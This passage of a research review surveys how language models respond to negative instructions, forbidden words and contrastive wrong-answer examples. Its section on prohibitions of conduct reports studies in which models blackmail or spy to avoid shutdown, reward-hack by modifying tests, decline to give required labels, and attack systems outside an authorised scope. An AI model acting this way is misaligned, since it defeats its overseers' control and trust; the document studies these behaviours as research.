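They interpret the small increase over the absent condition as leakage. However, outputs scored 0.299 when the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers. Any prohibition apparently moved the text towards the concept, and forbidding the concept itself moved it less than forbidding something unrelated. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the flower average includes outputs that named the concept and the average for the prohibited concept excludes them. Even so, it gives little reason to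 think that forbidding white bears moves a model's text towards them.

### Telling a model not to think about a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) looked for the concept in unrelated text rather than in the tokens that name it. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence and told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote.

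Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that represents aquariums by recording the activations after "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations matched that direction at each token of the sentence the model wrote, using unrelated words as a baseline.

Every model represented the word more strongly when the prompt said to think about it than when it said not to. In most models, however, the instruction not to think about the word still left its representation somewhat above the baseline on tokens otherwise unrelated to it.

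Lindsey also tested whether a "not" near the word was enough to lower the signal. In Opus 4.1, there was little or no difference in the signal between statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The models were therefore responding to the instruction. Promises of reward or punishment for thinking about the word had an effect similar to that of the instruction.

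In all the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline at the final layer, but in more recent models, such as Opus 4.1, it had returned to the baseline by then. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the final layer, so a signal that has disappeared by that point has little direct effect on that token. It could still affect later tokens, because attention heads at later positions can read the middle layers.

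*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeated the test on 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Under "don't think", the word's activation was close to the baseline and often slightly above it. The difference between "think" and "don't think" appeared even in the smallest model and showed no clear trend with size. This makes it less likely that the models monitor their own thoughts in any sophisticated way. The replication suggests a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks certain tokens as worth more or less attention.

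Among the Qwen models, the word's representation disappeared before the final layer most clearly in the two largest, with 32 and 235 billion parameters. It didn't disappear early in any of the Tulu models. But the Qwen and Gemma models almost always copied the sentence correctly, even when the representation lasted to the final layer, so a trace of a concept there doesn't mean that the model will write it.

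However, copying an unrelated sentence is an easy test of this. "Aquariums" is very unlikely to be the next word in the middle of a sentence about something else, so making it slightly more likely doesn't change what the model writes. "Unfortunately" is harder for the shop's bot to avoid, because the word would often fit in its replies to complaints.

### The missing comparison with a plain mention

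*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examined whether "don't think about X" activates X more than mentioning X does in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Neither Lindsey nor the replication focused on this comparison.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, translates a model's activations into words. For each word in the vocabulary, it estimates how much an activation raises the chance that the model will produce that word at that point or later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. A word can rank high without being a likely next token. When a prompt told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers.

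Gurnee and colleagues varied what the prompt told the model about a concept while it copied unrelated text. They counted how often the concept came top in the lens at any layer and position. In two of their tasks, one with members of a category and one with mental arithmetic, the results were:

| What the prompt contained | How often the concept came top |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the concept | Almost never |
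| A statement that the concept is irrelevant to the task | Well below a plain mention |
| An order not to think about the concept | About as often as a plain mention |
| A plain mention | On most trials |
| An instruction to concentrate on the concept | Slightly more often than a plain mention |

Telling the model not to think about the concept thus activated it, but almost entirely because the instruction mentioned the concept. The word "not" barely raised or lowered the activation. The measure had some room to show an increase if forbidding the thought had caused one, since telling the model to concentrate on the concept scored higher than just mentioning it.

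The success of "irrelevant" is less certain, because in the replication on open models these wordings gave no more control than "think" and "don't think". The replication used Lindsey's measure rather than the Jacobian lens, so the disagreement could come from either the models or the measures.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about 40 concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept ranked among the lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also ranked there in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. These words never appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept. When they told the version of the model before post-training not to think about it, the rates were 17% and 30%.

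Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as the model noticing that it has failed to suppress a thought, which would resemble Wegner's monitoring process. The words could equally be a response to the instruction, since a text containing "whatever you do, don't" often goes on to describe a failure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to remove the forbidden concept from the activations and see whether "damn" disappears too.

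The activation may also be useful. In one task, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model needed the concept's representation in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but didn't need it to name the concept. To keep a word out of its reply, a model needs some information about which word to avoid. A high probe score for a forbidden concept can therefore reflect the process by which the model follows the prohibition, and evaluators shouldn't treat it as a sign that the prohibition is failing.

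### Which white bear claim the evidence supports

The experiments suggest that telling a model to avoid a named concept makes the concept more active inside the model than not mentioning it. The effect appears in many models and with several methods, and it sometimes extends to tokens unrelated to the concept.

These results give little support to the claim that forbidding a concept activates it more than mentioning it does. The closest comparison found the two about equal, and an instruction to use or think about the concept generally activated it more than a prohibition did. The exceptions, such as a few attention heads and the last token in early layers, are local and have simpler possible explanations. In this respect, the models are more like Wang and colleagues' subjects without mental load, who had a suppressed thought less often than people who were concentrating on it.

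So a ban on "unfortunately" in the shop's prompt will probably activate the word about as much as a neutral note about it would. The ban may still be worth including, because the model may leave the word out of its replies anyway.

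## When a "do not" instruction fails

A forbidden word can be active inside a model without appearing in the reply. Whether it appears depends largely on how likely the model would be to use it without the prohibition. Rana calls this likelihood semantic pressure, and measured how it affects prohibitions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

### Semantic pressure

Rana's 2,500 prompts include idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, everyday knowledge and some surreal sentences. Each prompt asks for exactly one English word. The prohibition version also tells the model not to use the expected word, such as "beans", anywhere in its answer. Rana randomly sampled 16 answers per prompt, for a total of 40,000 answers under the prohibition.

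Semantic pressure, P₀, is the probability that the answer's first word is the expected one when nothing forbids it. It is a sum over the ways to write the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS":

P₀ = Σ P(spelling) × P(the word ends there, given that spelling)

The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and "PARIS" 0.05, and the word ended there 99% of the time, P₀ would be 0.84.

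Rana then fitted a curve for the probability p that an answer breaks the prohibition:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For a word with P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and p is about 6%. For a word with P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and p is about 39%. The measured rates rise in the same way:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
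|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

A prohibition that often fails can still be useful. Prohibitions fail most often on words that were likely to appear, but they also prevent the most uses of those words. On the fitted curve, forbidding a word with a 90% chance of appearing prevents about 51 uses in 100 answers, while forbidding a word with a 10% chance prevents about 4.

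The curve accounts for 93% of the variation between the five averages in the table, but it predicts single cases much less well because prompts with the same pressure differ widely. The shop could estimate the pressure behind "unfortunately" by counting how often the bot uses the word without a ban. It shouldn't read a failure rate off Rana's curve, though, because the curve describes one-word answers from one model.

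### Weak suppression and priming

Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's greedy answer still contained the forbidden word. By this measure, 624 prompts failed and 1,876 succeeded. If naming the word were the main cause of failure, the prohibition should usually have made the word more likely in the failures.

| Effect of the prohibition on the word's probability | Failures | Successes |
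|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27% | 13% |
| Left it unchanged or lowered it by up to 0.1 | 33% | 33% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 40% | 54% |

In almost three quarters of failures, the prohibition either had little effect on the word's probability or lowered it too little to change the answer. Weak suppression therefore describes most failures better than priming does. Based on the percentages, the probability rose in about 410 prompts, but the instruction still succeeded in about 240 of them.

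Priming was more typical of failures at low pressure. Of the 1,004 prompts with P₀ below 0.2, 62 failed, and in those the prohibition raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. In the 942 successes, it lowered the probability by 0.02. When P₀ was 0.8 or more, the prohibition lowered the probability by 0.90 in successes and by 0.19 in failures.

Part of this gap follows from how Rana sorted the prompts. Suppose two words start with a probability of 0.9, and the prohibition lowers one to 0.8 and the other to 0.1. The first will almost certainly still be the greedy answer, so it counts as a failure, and the second counts as a success. Failures will show weak suppression whatever caused the difference between the two words. Rana acknowledges this but treats the increase at low pressure as a separate finding. That increase also largely follows from the sorting, because a word that starts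 at 0.1 can rarely become the model's top choice unless its probability rises.

Averaging over both failures and successes avoids the problem. At high pressure, Rana's figures give an average fall of (465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) / 903, or about 0.56. At low pressure, they give an average change of (942 × 0.02 − 62 × 0.41) / 1,004, a rise of a little under 0.01. So the prohibition helped a great deal with words the model was likely to use, but on average did not help with unlikely ones. The small rise would count as ironic rebound, but its exact size is uncertain because the published figures are rounded.

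### Where the outcome is settled

One explanation for the failures is that the model attends to the forbidden word and overlooks "Do not". Rana tested this by comparing how much attention each received just before the model answered. The forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't distinguish failures from successes. The first version of Rana's paper sorted failures into types without checking how often the signs used to sort them also appeared in successes. For the current version, Rana corrected this and several technical errors and reran all the experiments.

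The two groups do separate in the network's last layers. Rana converted the activations at each of the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, into a provisional probability for the forbidden word. Up to layer 21, this probability was close to zero in every condition. For high-pressure prompts without the prohibition, it then rose similarly in both groups, reaching 0.94 for prompts that failed once the prohibition was added and 0.93 for those that succeeded. With the prohibition, it peaked around layer 25 in successes and ended at 0.22. In failures, it kept rising and ended at 0.86.

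Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. At layer 27, the feed-forward part raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 in high-pressure failures and by 9.7 in successes. Attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and by 1.2 in successes. Both contributions to the logit were therefore higher in failures, by 2.7 for the feed-forward part and 0.4 for attention.

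To test cause and effect, Rana ran prompts with the prohibition and replaced the activations at the answer position with those from a run without it. Replacing them at layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect. When the prohibition had worked, replacing them at layer 25 or earlier raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07, while replacing them at layer 26 raised it by 0.24. After an earlier replacement, the last layers can evidently still suppress the word because their attention heads can attend to the prohibition elsewhere in the context. Replacing the activations at layer 27 raised the probability by 0.38, but no layers follow it, so this replacement just reproduces the result without the prohibition.

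In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, as if the prohibition had primed it. But Rana drew equal numbers of failures from all five pressure bands for this test, although 70% of all failures were in the highest band. The sample therefore heavily overrepresented low-pressure failures, where the prohibition tends to raise the word's probability, so the result doesn't describe the typical failure.

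Work on negated questions also points to the late layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B contain components that process negation correctly even when the final answer is wrong. Late-layer attention led to wrong answers by promoting simple shortcuts, and ablating it greatly improved accuracy. In Rana's model, however, late attention pushed against the forbidden word, so the two studies don't support a single account of which component causes the failure.

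Zhou and colleagues also found that the models handle a phrase such as "not gas" in two ways. Some attention heads suppress concepts related to gas, and other components build a representation of the whole phrase that makes liquids and solids more likely. The second process was more prominent. The first has some support from Yoon and colleagues, who found that heads supporting the original answer attend less to the answer's tokens when the question is negated.

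If models avoid a word largely by representing the alternatives, prohibitions should be harder to follow when there are no good alternatives. In Rana's task, which is an extreme case, the model has to name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris". A support bot, by contrast, can usually rewrite a sentence to avoid a forbidden word.

### Forbidding words in Taboo

*Don't Say It!* gives the model this freedom. The study used 194 Italian Taboo cards, each with a target word to describe and a list of forbidden words. It compared three ways of keeping the forbidden words out of the description.

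The simplest method was a prohibition in the prompt, which covered the listed words and any others with the same root. Another method blocked the words during decoding. One version ruled out every token that could belong to a forbidden word before the model began. A less restrictive version checked each word as the model finished it, and made the model go back and choose again if the word was forbidden.

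The last method edited the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, identified the feature most active for each forbidden word. The researchers then pushed the model's activations away from those features as it wrote, without mentioning the forbidden words in the prompt. These are the results for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model:

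| Method | Descriptions that used a forbidden word exactly | Descriptions that broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 52.1% | 34.0% |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 2.6% | 91.2% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 0% | 98.5% |
| Finished words checked and replaced | 0% | 96.4% |
| Activations edited | 31.4% | 55.7% |

The prompt named every forbidden word and still cut exact uses of those words by 95% compared with a prompt that named none. This is strong evidence against the idea that naming a word in a prohibition generally backfires. Editing the activations was much less effective, and 45% of the resulting descriptions slipped into another language.

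Blocking words guarantees they don't appear, but it can also block harmless text. One card forbade the Italian phrase "per la miseria". Blocking its tokens in advance ruled out 2,171 tokens, including common words, because "per" and "la" are short. Blocking can also cause other mistakes. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote without reasoning first, it gave away the target word in 17.5% of descriptions with either kind of blocking, but in 3.1% with the prohibition.

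The prohibition was less reliable in that model. It reduced exact uses from 55.2% to 16.0% without reasoning, and from 45.9% to 1.0% with reasoning. Reasoning probably helps, since it lets the model check a draft against the list. But the researchers used a repetition penalty only in the reasoning runs. This setting makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. In common software it also applies to tokens from the prompt, so it may have suppressed the listed words directly.

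The descriptions must also help a player guess the target. Human players guessed it from 23% of the descriptions written under a prompt prohibition (15 of 64 guesses) and 38% of those written with blocking (24 of 63). The researchers suggest that prohibitions make models overly cautious and their descriptions less informative, but with so few guesses, the difference could be due to chance.

### Results from older models

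Negative instructions have a poor reputation partly because earlier models handled them badly. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) asked models for wrong answers on nine datasets, with instructions such as "Generate the incorrect answer to the following question". As GPT-3 models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, they got better at the ordinary task and worse at the negated one.

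Average accuracy across the ordinary and negated tasks stayed near 50%. With two answer options, a model that ignores the negation would average exactly 50%. For example, if it answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly and makes the same choices when asked for the wrong answer, it scores 20% on the negated version. Jang and colleagues tried several methods, including adding examples and further training, but the best was still 31.3 points behind three 13-year-olds.

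The prompts in this experiment didn't name a forbidden output, so the results show that the models ignored an instruction, not that it primed them. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that do name one in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. They wrote conversations that lead naturally towards a topic, such as a rival brand, and told the model to avoid it. GPT-4 then judged whether the next reply mentioned the topic.

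| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes-7B after extra training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B after extra training | 34% | 15% |

The paper's introduction describes a paradox in which mentioning a topic makes a model more likely to raise it, even when the model is told not to. In the results, this happened only with OpenHermes-7B, and the increase was 3 points. The larger OpenHermes model ignored the prohibition, and the other two models followed it to some extent.

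The extra training used pairs of replies, one that mentioned a forbidden topic and a revised one that didn't, and taught the models to prefer the revision. Afterwards, the models mentioned the test topics about half as often as before when told to avoid them, and as often as before otherwise. The test topics were also different from those in the training data, so the models had learned to follow prohibitions in general rather than to avoid particular topics. This suggests that a model's response to "do not" depends heavily on its training, and that developers can improve it without changing the prompt.

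The Taboo results suggest that later models are better at this, but Yoon and colleagues found that they still make mistakes on negated questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. Avoiding a listed word is a different skill from working out what a negated sentence implies, so a model that does one well may still fail at the other.

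### Prohibitions on conduct

A prompt can also forbid an action, such as cheating on a test or threatening someone. Breaking this kind of rule may help the model, because the forbidden action can be the easiest way to complete its task.

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment put models in simulated companies where harmful actions would help them reach a goal or avoid being shut down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that a direct instruction against blackmail or espionage made this behaviour less common but left it well above zero. It argues that the incentive in the scenario often outweighs the instruction. This resembles Rana's account of words, with the incentive in place of semantic pressure, though nobody has fitted a similar curve for conduct.

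Coding tests give more exact rates. To test for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's author didn't intend, researchers can set a task that has no honest solution and count how often the model appears to solve it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates below for two models, with and without a prompt against hacking, on one set of coding tasks and one set that involved operating a computer through its screen.

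| Task and model | Hacking without the anti-hacking prompt | Hacking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The prompt reduced hacking in three of the four comparisons, and by a larger proportion in the newer model. The increase for Opus 4.6 on computer use is only weak evidence of ironic rebound. If each condition had 80 trials, for example, the margin of error on that difference would be about 14 points, almost twice the increase.

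The wording of a prompt can matter more than whether it contains a prohibition. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so the model could pass only by cheating. All four of their prompts said "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", but GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks ranged from 92% to 1%, depending on the rest of the prompt.

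Every prompt banned changes to the tests. Under the two loosest prompts, which added little beyond asking for a working function, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated in more than 85% of tasks. The strictest prompt also told the model to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to tailor its code to pass them. Under this prompt, GPT-5 cheated in 1% of tasks and o3 in 33%. The experiment can't show what the ban achieved by itself, because no prompt omitted it, but it does show that the overall rate of cheating can stay very high when only one method is banned.

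One reason is that models can cheat without changing the tests. Some wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. On larger software tasks, OpenAI's models used a mixture of methods, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the prompt had forbidden. A ban can therefore fail because it's too narrow or because the model disregards it, and covering more methods can fix only the first problem.

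Strict wording also helped much less on those larger tasks. GPT-5 cheated in 66% of them with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55% to 50%. When Zhong and colleagues let the models end a task by flagging a problem for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

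A clearer rule can also lead a model to refuse a task instead of doing it correctly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions. They told the models that answers labelled "non-compliant" would become negative training examples. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant", but Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. A stricter definition that explicitly covered ethical refusals reduced wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model still gave the correct label in only about 18% of calls. In 75.6%, it gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose.

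The largest reported improvement on blackmail came from training. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in these tests. The company had trained them on documents about the values it wants Claude to have and on stories of AIs behaving well under pressure. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. Safety instructions in the prompt of Anthropic's chat app also improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so instructions, including prohibitions, can still help a model that already has safety training.

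Training can also make a model less likely to follow limits set in its prompt. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that it could exploit for reward. In a simulated security test, the prompt said that the model had access to the real internet and that no targets outside the test were in scope. The model attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in the simulations.

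## Labelled wrong answers as teaching examples

A prompt writer can show a labelled wrong answer next to a good answer to the same question, instead of only forbidding the wrong one. Researchers call this a contrastive demonstration. In several experiments, such pairs improved a model's answers, and these results are the best evidence for putting bad examples in a prompt.

### What a wrong answer adds

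The shop's prompt might contain this pair:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | My mug arrived broken. |
| Good reply | I'm sorry your mug broke. A new one will go out today. |
| Bad reply | We apologise for any inconvenience. A new one will go out today. |

From the good reply alone, a model could take the rule to be "apologise, then say what happens next", which a stock apology would satisfy. The bad reply rules out that reading because it ends with the same sentence as the good one, so the problem must be its opening, which could have answered any complaint. A second good reply wouldn't show the boundary between good and bad replies as clearly, because it would only be another example of a good one.

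When a question has only one right answer, that answer already excludes all the others. Suppose James writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Adding 312 as a wrong answer gives the model no more information about the right one, but it can draw attention to a likely mistake, in this case forgetting one of the friends.

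### Worked solutions with shuffled numbers

The letter problem comes from the best-known experiment with such pairs. In chain-of-thought prompting, each example includes the reasoning behind its answer, so that the model writes out its own reasoning too. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a wrong explanation to each example and labelled it as wrong. They generated the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers, equations and names in the right ones, so that James, for example, writes each friend 624 pages a week and 12 pages a year.

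They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four examples per prompt and tested it on seven datasets. Accuracy rose on all of them, by between 4 and 16 percentage points. These are four of the results:

| Dataset | Answers without reasoning | Right reasoning | Right and wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27.4% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 69.3% | 67.2% | 81.6% |
| ASDIV (arithmetic) | 75.8% | 70.8% | 84.4% |
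| Bamboogle (factual questions) | 12.0% | 40.8% | 56.8% |

These gains can't come from warning the model about likely mistakes, because it would rarely make the shuffled mistakes on its own. In a preliminary test, Chia and colleagues compared five kinds of bad explanation, including one that answered a question about chocolates by discussing the length of someone's hair. All five raised accuracy, and explanations with ordinary logical errors raised it least.

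The content of the reasoning also mattered little in earlier work without labels. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) replaced the reasoning in every example with invalid steps, and Chia and colleagues cite its finding that performance stayed similar. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) used nonsensical steps that still ended in the right answers. If unlabelled nonsense does no harm and labelled nonsense helps, whatever its content, the benefit may come from something other than learning about mistakes.

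One possible explanation is the software that marks the answers. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on GSM8K with better code for finding the final answer in the model's text. This changed the scores by more than 10 points, and the contrastive prompt then did no better than the ordinary one, or did worse.

The original results show signs of the same problem. On SVAMP and ASDIV, adding correct reasoning lowered accuracy compared with no reasoning. That is odd for arithmetic, but it could easily happen if the software often missed the answer at the end of a longer text. The gains on GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDIV are therefore weak evidence that wrong answers teach the model anything.

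### Real mistakes, with and without explanations

In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) collected wrong solutions from older or smaller models. They put eight questions in each prompt, each with a wrong and a right solution. They compared this with eight right solutions alone, and with pairs that also included an explanation of the error. They tested seven models on four sets of maths problems.

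Pairs without explanations beat right solutions alone in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Average gain over right solutions alone | Average gain over pairs with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution is right | 5.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Correct a wrong solution | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Solve a new problem | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |

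Samples of wrong solutions help with judging and correcting, which is unsurprising because both tasks involve wrong solutions. Most prompt writers want the model to solve new problems, and on that task the gains were small on average and uneven. Command R+ and its later version gained 10.2 and 10.7 points on GSM8K, together almost half of the total gain across all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The smaller Command R got worse on three of the four datasets, including a drop from 77.6% to 70.1% on ASDIV.

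Wrong solutions also make a prompt longer, which might help by itself. Alazraki and colleagues therefore tested a prompt of similar length with fourteen right solutions. The eight pairs still did better in more than 80% of combinations across all tasks. However, Command R, its later version and WizardLM were better at solving GSM8K problems with the extra right solutions. This control is more useful than a comparison with eight right solutions, because someone with room for a wrong answer could usually add another right one instead.

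Explaining the errors seems to have been unnecessary. The models had to explain their verdicts on new solutions, and four annotators rated 300 of these explanations from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.98 when the prompt paired right and wrong solutions without explaining the errors, 1.01 when it also explained them, and 0.68 when it contained only right solutions. The models could apparently work out what was wrong with a solution when they were also shown the right one.

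### Rules written from mistakes

Zhang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They believe that explicit lessons are the key to learning from mistakes, and their method, LEAP, puts the lessons in the prompt and leaves the wrong answers out. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a few example questions, usually three, 15 times each with random sampling.
2. The software keeps the wrong answers by comparing them with the known right ones.
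3. The model compares each wrong answer with the right one and writes a general principle, such as to round numbers only at the end of a calculation. It can then condense these principles into about five.
4. The principles go into an ordinary prompt along with the original questions and their right answers.

The results varied widely between models:

| Model and dataset | Ordinary prompt | With all principles | With condensed principles |
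|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 72.1% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 36.4% | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo, DROP | 83.4% | 83.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemini Pro, HotpotQA | 28.3% | 23.7% | 25.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 52.5% | 50.6% | 47.0% |

Llama-2-70B did no better when GPT-4 wrote the principles, so the quality of the principles was probably not the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues think the model wasn't good enough at following them. They attribute Gemini Pro's losses to principles that were too specific to the examples they came from.

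The baseline contained no principles, so GPT-4's gain on DROP shows that its principles helped. But similar advice drawn from right answers might have helped as much.

*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a model compares a right and a wrong answer and writes a rule of fewer than 32 words that starts with "Avoid" or "Do not". The rule replaces the wrong answer, so the model has much less bad text to copy, but the rule can fail in the same ways as any other prohibition.

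### Pairs that show a style

Contrastive pairs may be most useful for qualities that are hard to put into words. In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) took questions from a cooking site and Reddit. They used each question's top-rated answer as the good example and its lowest-rated answer as the bad one. In some prompts, the model also had to describe the difference between the two before writing its own answer.

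They added one task with a clear criterion, which was to write a sentence containing five given words. The bad examples were the model's own failed attempts. The table shows how often the models succeeded:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| Two good | 77.2% | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| One good and one bad | 80.1% | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| Model's description of the difference, without the pair | 79.0% | 84.0% | 90.3% |
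| The pair and the description | 83.0% | 87.2% | 94.3% |

For all three models, adding a bad example to a good one helped more than adding a second good one. The comparison is fair because the prompts are about equally long. The pair of good and bad examples also did better than the description alone, so the description left out something useful. This goes against the view that explicit lessons matter most, though adding the description to the pair helped too. The gains are modest for a test of 500 items, and the p-value for GPT-4's best result was 0.045.

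The effect was less clear on questions of taste. GPT-4 rated its own answers to the cooking questions at 0.582 out of 1 after two good examples and 0.610 after the pair with a description. Similarity to the top-rated answer rose only from 0.841 to 0.847.

Gao and Das also tried using the model's own ordinary answers as bad examples in place of the low-rated human ones. These worked about as well, and sometimes better. People often vote an answer down because it is rude or breaks the site's rules, which a chat model would rarely do. The model's own answers are more likely to be bland or impersonal, so they better illustrate the faults it needs to avoid. For the shop, this suggests taking bad examples from the bot's transcripts instead of inventing terrible replies.

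SMILE, the method in *The Value of Being Wrong*, takes this idea further by choosing the model's past mistakes to suit each new question. It puts them after a set of ordinary correct examples to warn the model about the mistake it may make.

### Prompts in which wrong answers did not help

Negative examples did much worse in earlier experiments. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) collected 61 tasks with the instructions their creators wrote for human workers. The instructions for each task contained an average of 4.9 good examples and 2.2 bad ones, with reasons. The researchers scored outputs from 0 to 100 by how much they overlapped with a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 24 with the full instructions and 44 without the bad examples.

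The drop in score was far smaller for BART, a 140-million-parameter model that the researchers had trained on instructions of this kind. It scored 32 with bad examples and 35 without them on a random selection of new tasks. Training had evidently helped it handle the format, but not benefit from it.

A larger follow-up, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), found that adding bad examples had almost no effect. It trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different kinds of instructions and tested them on new tasks. The version given a definition and two good examples scored 54.3, as did the version also given two bad examples. With explanations as well, the score was 52.6. A version trained without bad examples lost only 0.8 points when they appeared in the test.

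These prompts listed good and bad examples separately, each with its own input, so the model couldn't compare two answers to the same question. That might explain why the prompts did worse than the pairs Alazraki and colleagues used. The models were also older and weaker at following instructions, and no experiment here changes one of these factors while holding the other fixed.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) ran a later comparison using GPT-3.5-Turbo in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*. Their software sorted a set of questions by whether the model had answered them correctly. One prompt then showed the model a right answer to one similar question and a wrong answer to another, and told it to avoid the mistakes in the wrong answer.

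| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | Joining last letters of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 81.8% | 73.6% | 41.8% |
| Two right, chosen at random | 77.7% | 81.8% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| Two right, from similar questions | 73.1% | 81.8% | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| One right and one wrong, from similar questions | 71.7% | 77.6% | 71.5% | 67.7% |
| Two right, chosen with the help of mistakes | 77.4% | 84.1% | 75.9% | 83.3% |

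Across the study's seven datasets, the prompt with a wrong answer never beat two right answers to similar questions, and it always did worse than two random right answers. The right and wrong answers again belonged to different questions. The wrong answer also replaced a right one, but losing that right answer can't fully explain the result. On GSM8K, two similar right answers did worse than no examples at all. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* found that some correct examples also did worse than none in film review classification, so a prompt with only right answers isn't always a safe baseline.

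### Wrong answers used outside the prompt

The last row of the table shows the method that Liang and colleagues propose, which uses the model's past mistakes to choose examples but puts no wrong answers in the prompt. For each new question, the software finds similar questions that the model once got wrong. It then looks for correctly answered questions that resemble them, and uses those as the examples.

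This worked best for joining the last letters of words, where accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with random examples. The differences on the other datasets were small. Despite the paper's title, these results don't show that a model learns from wrong answers in its context, because the context never contains any.

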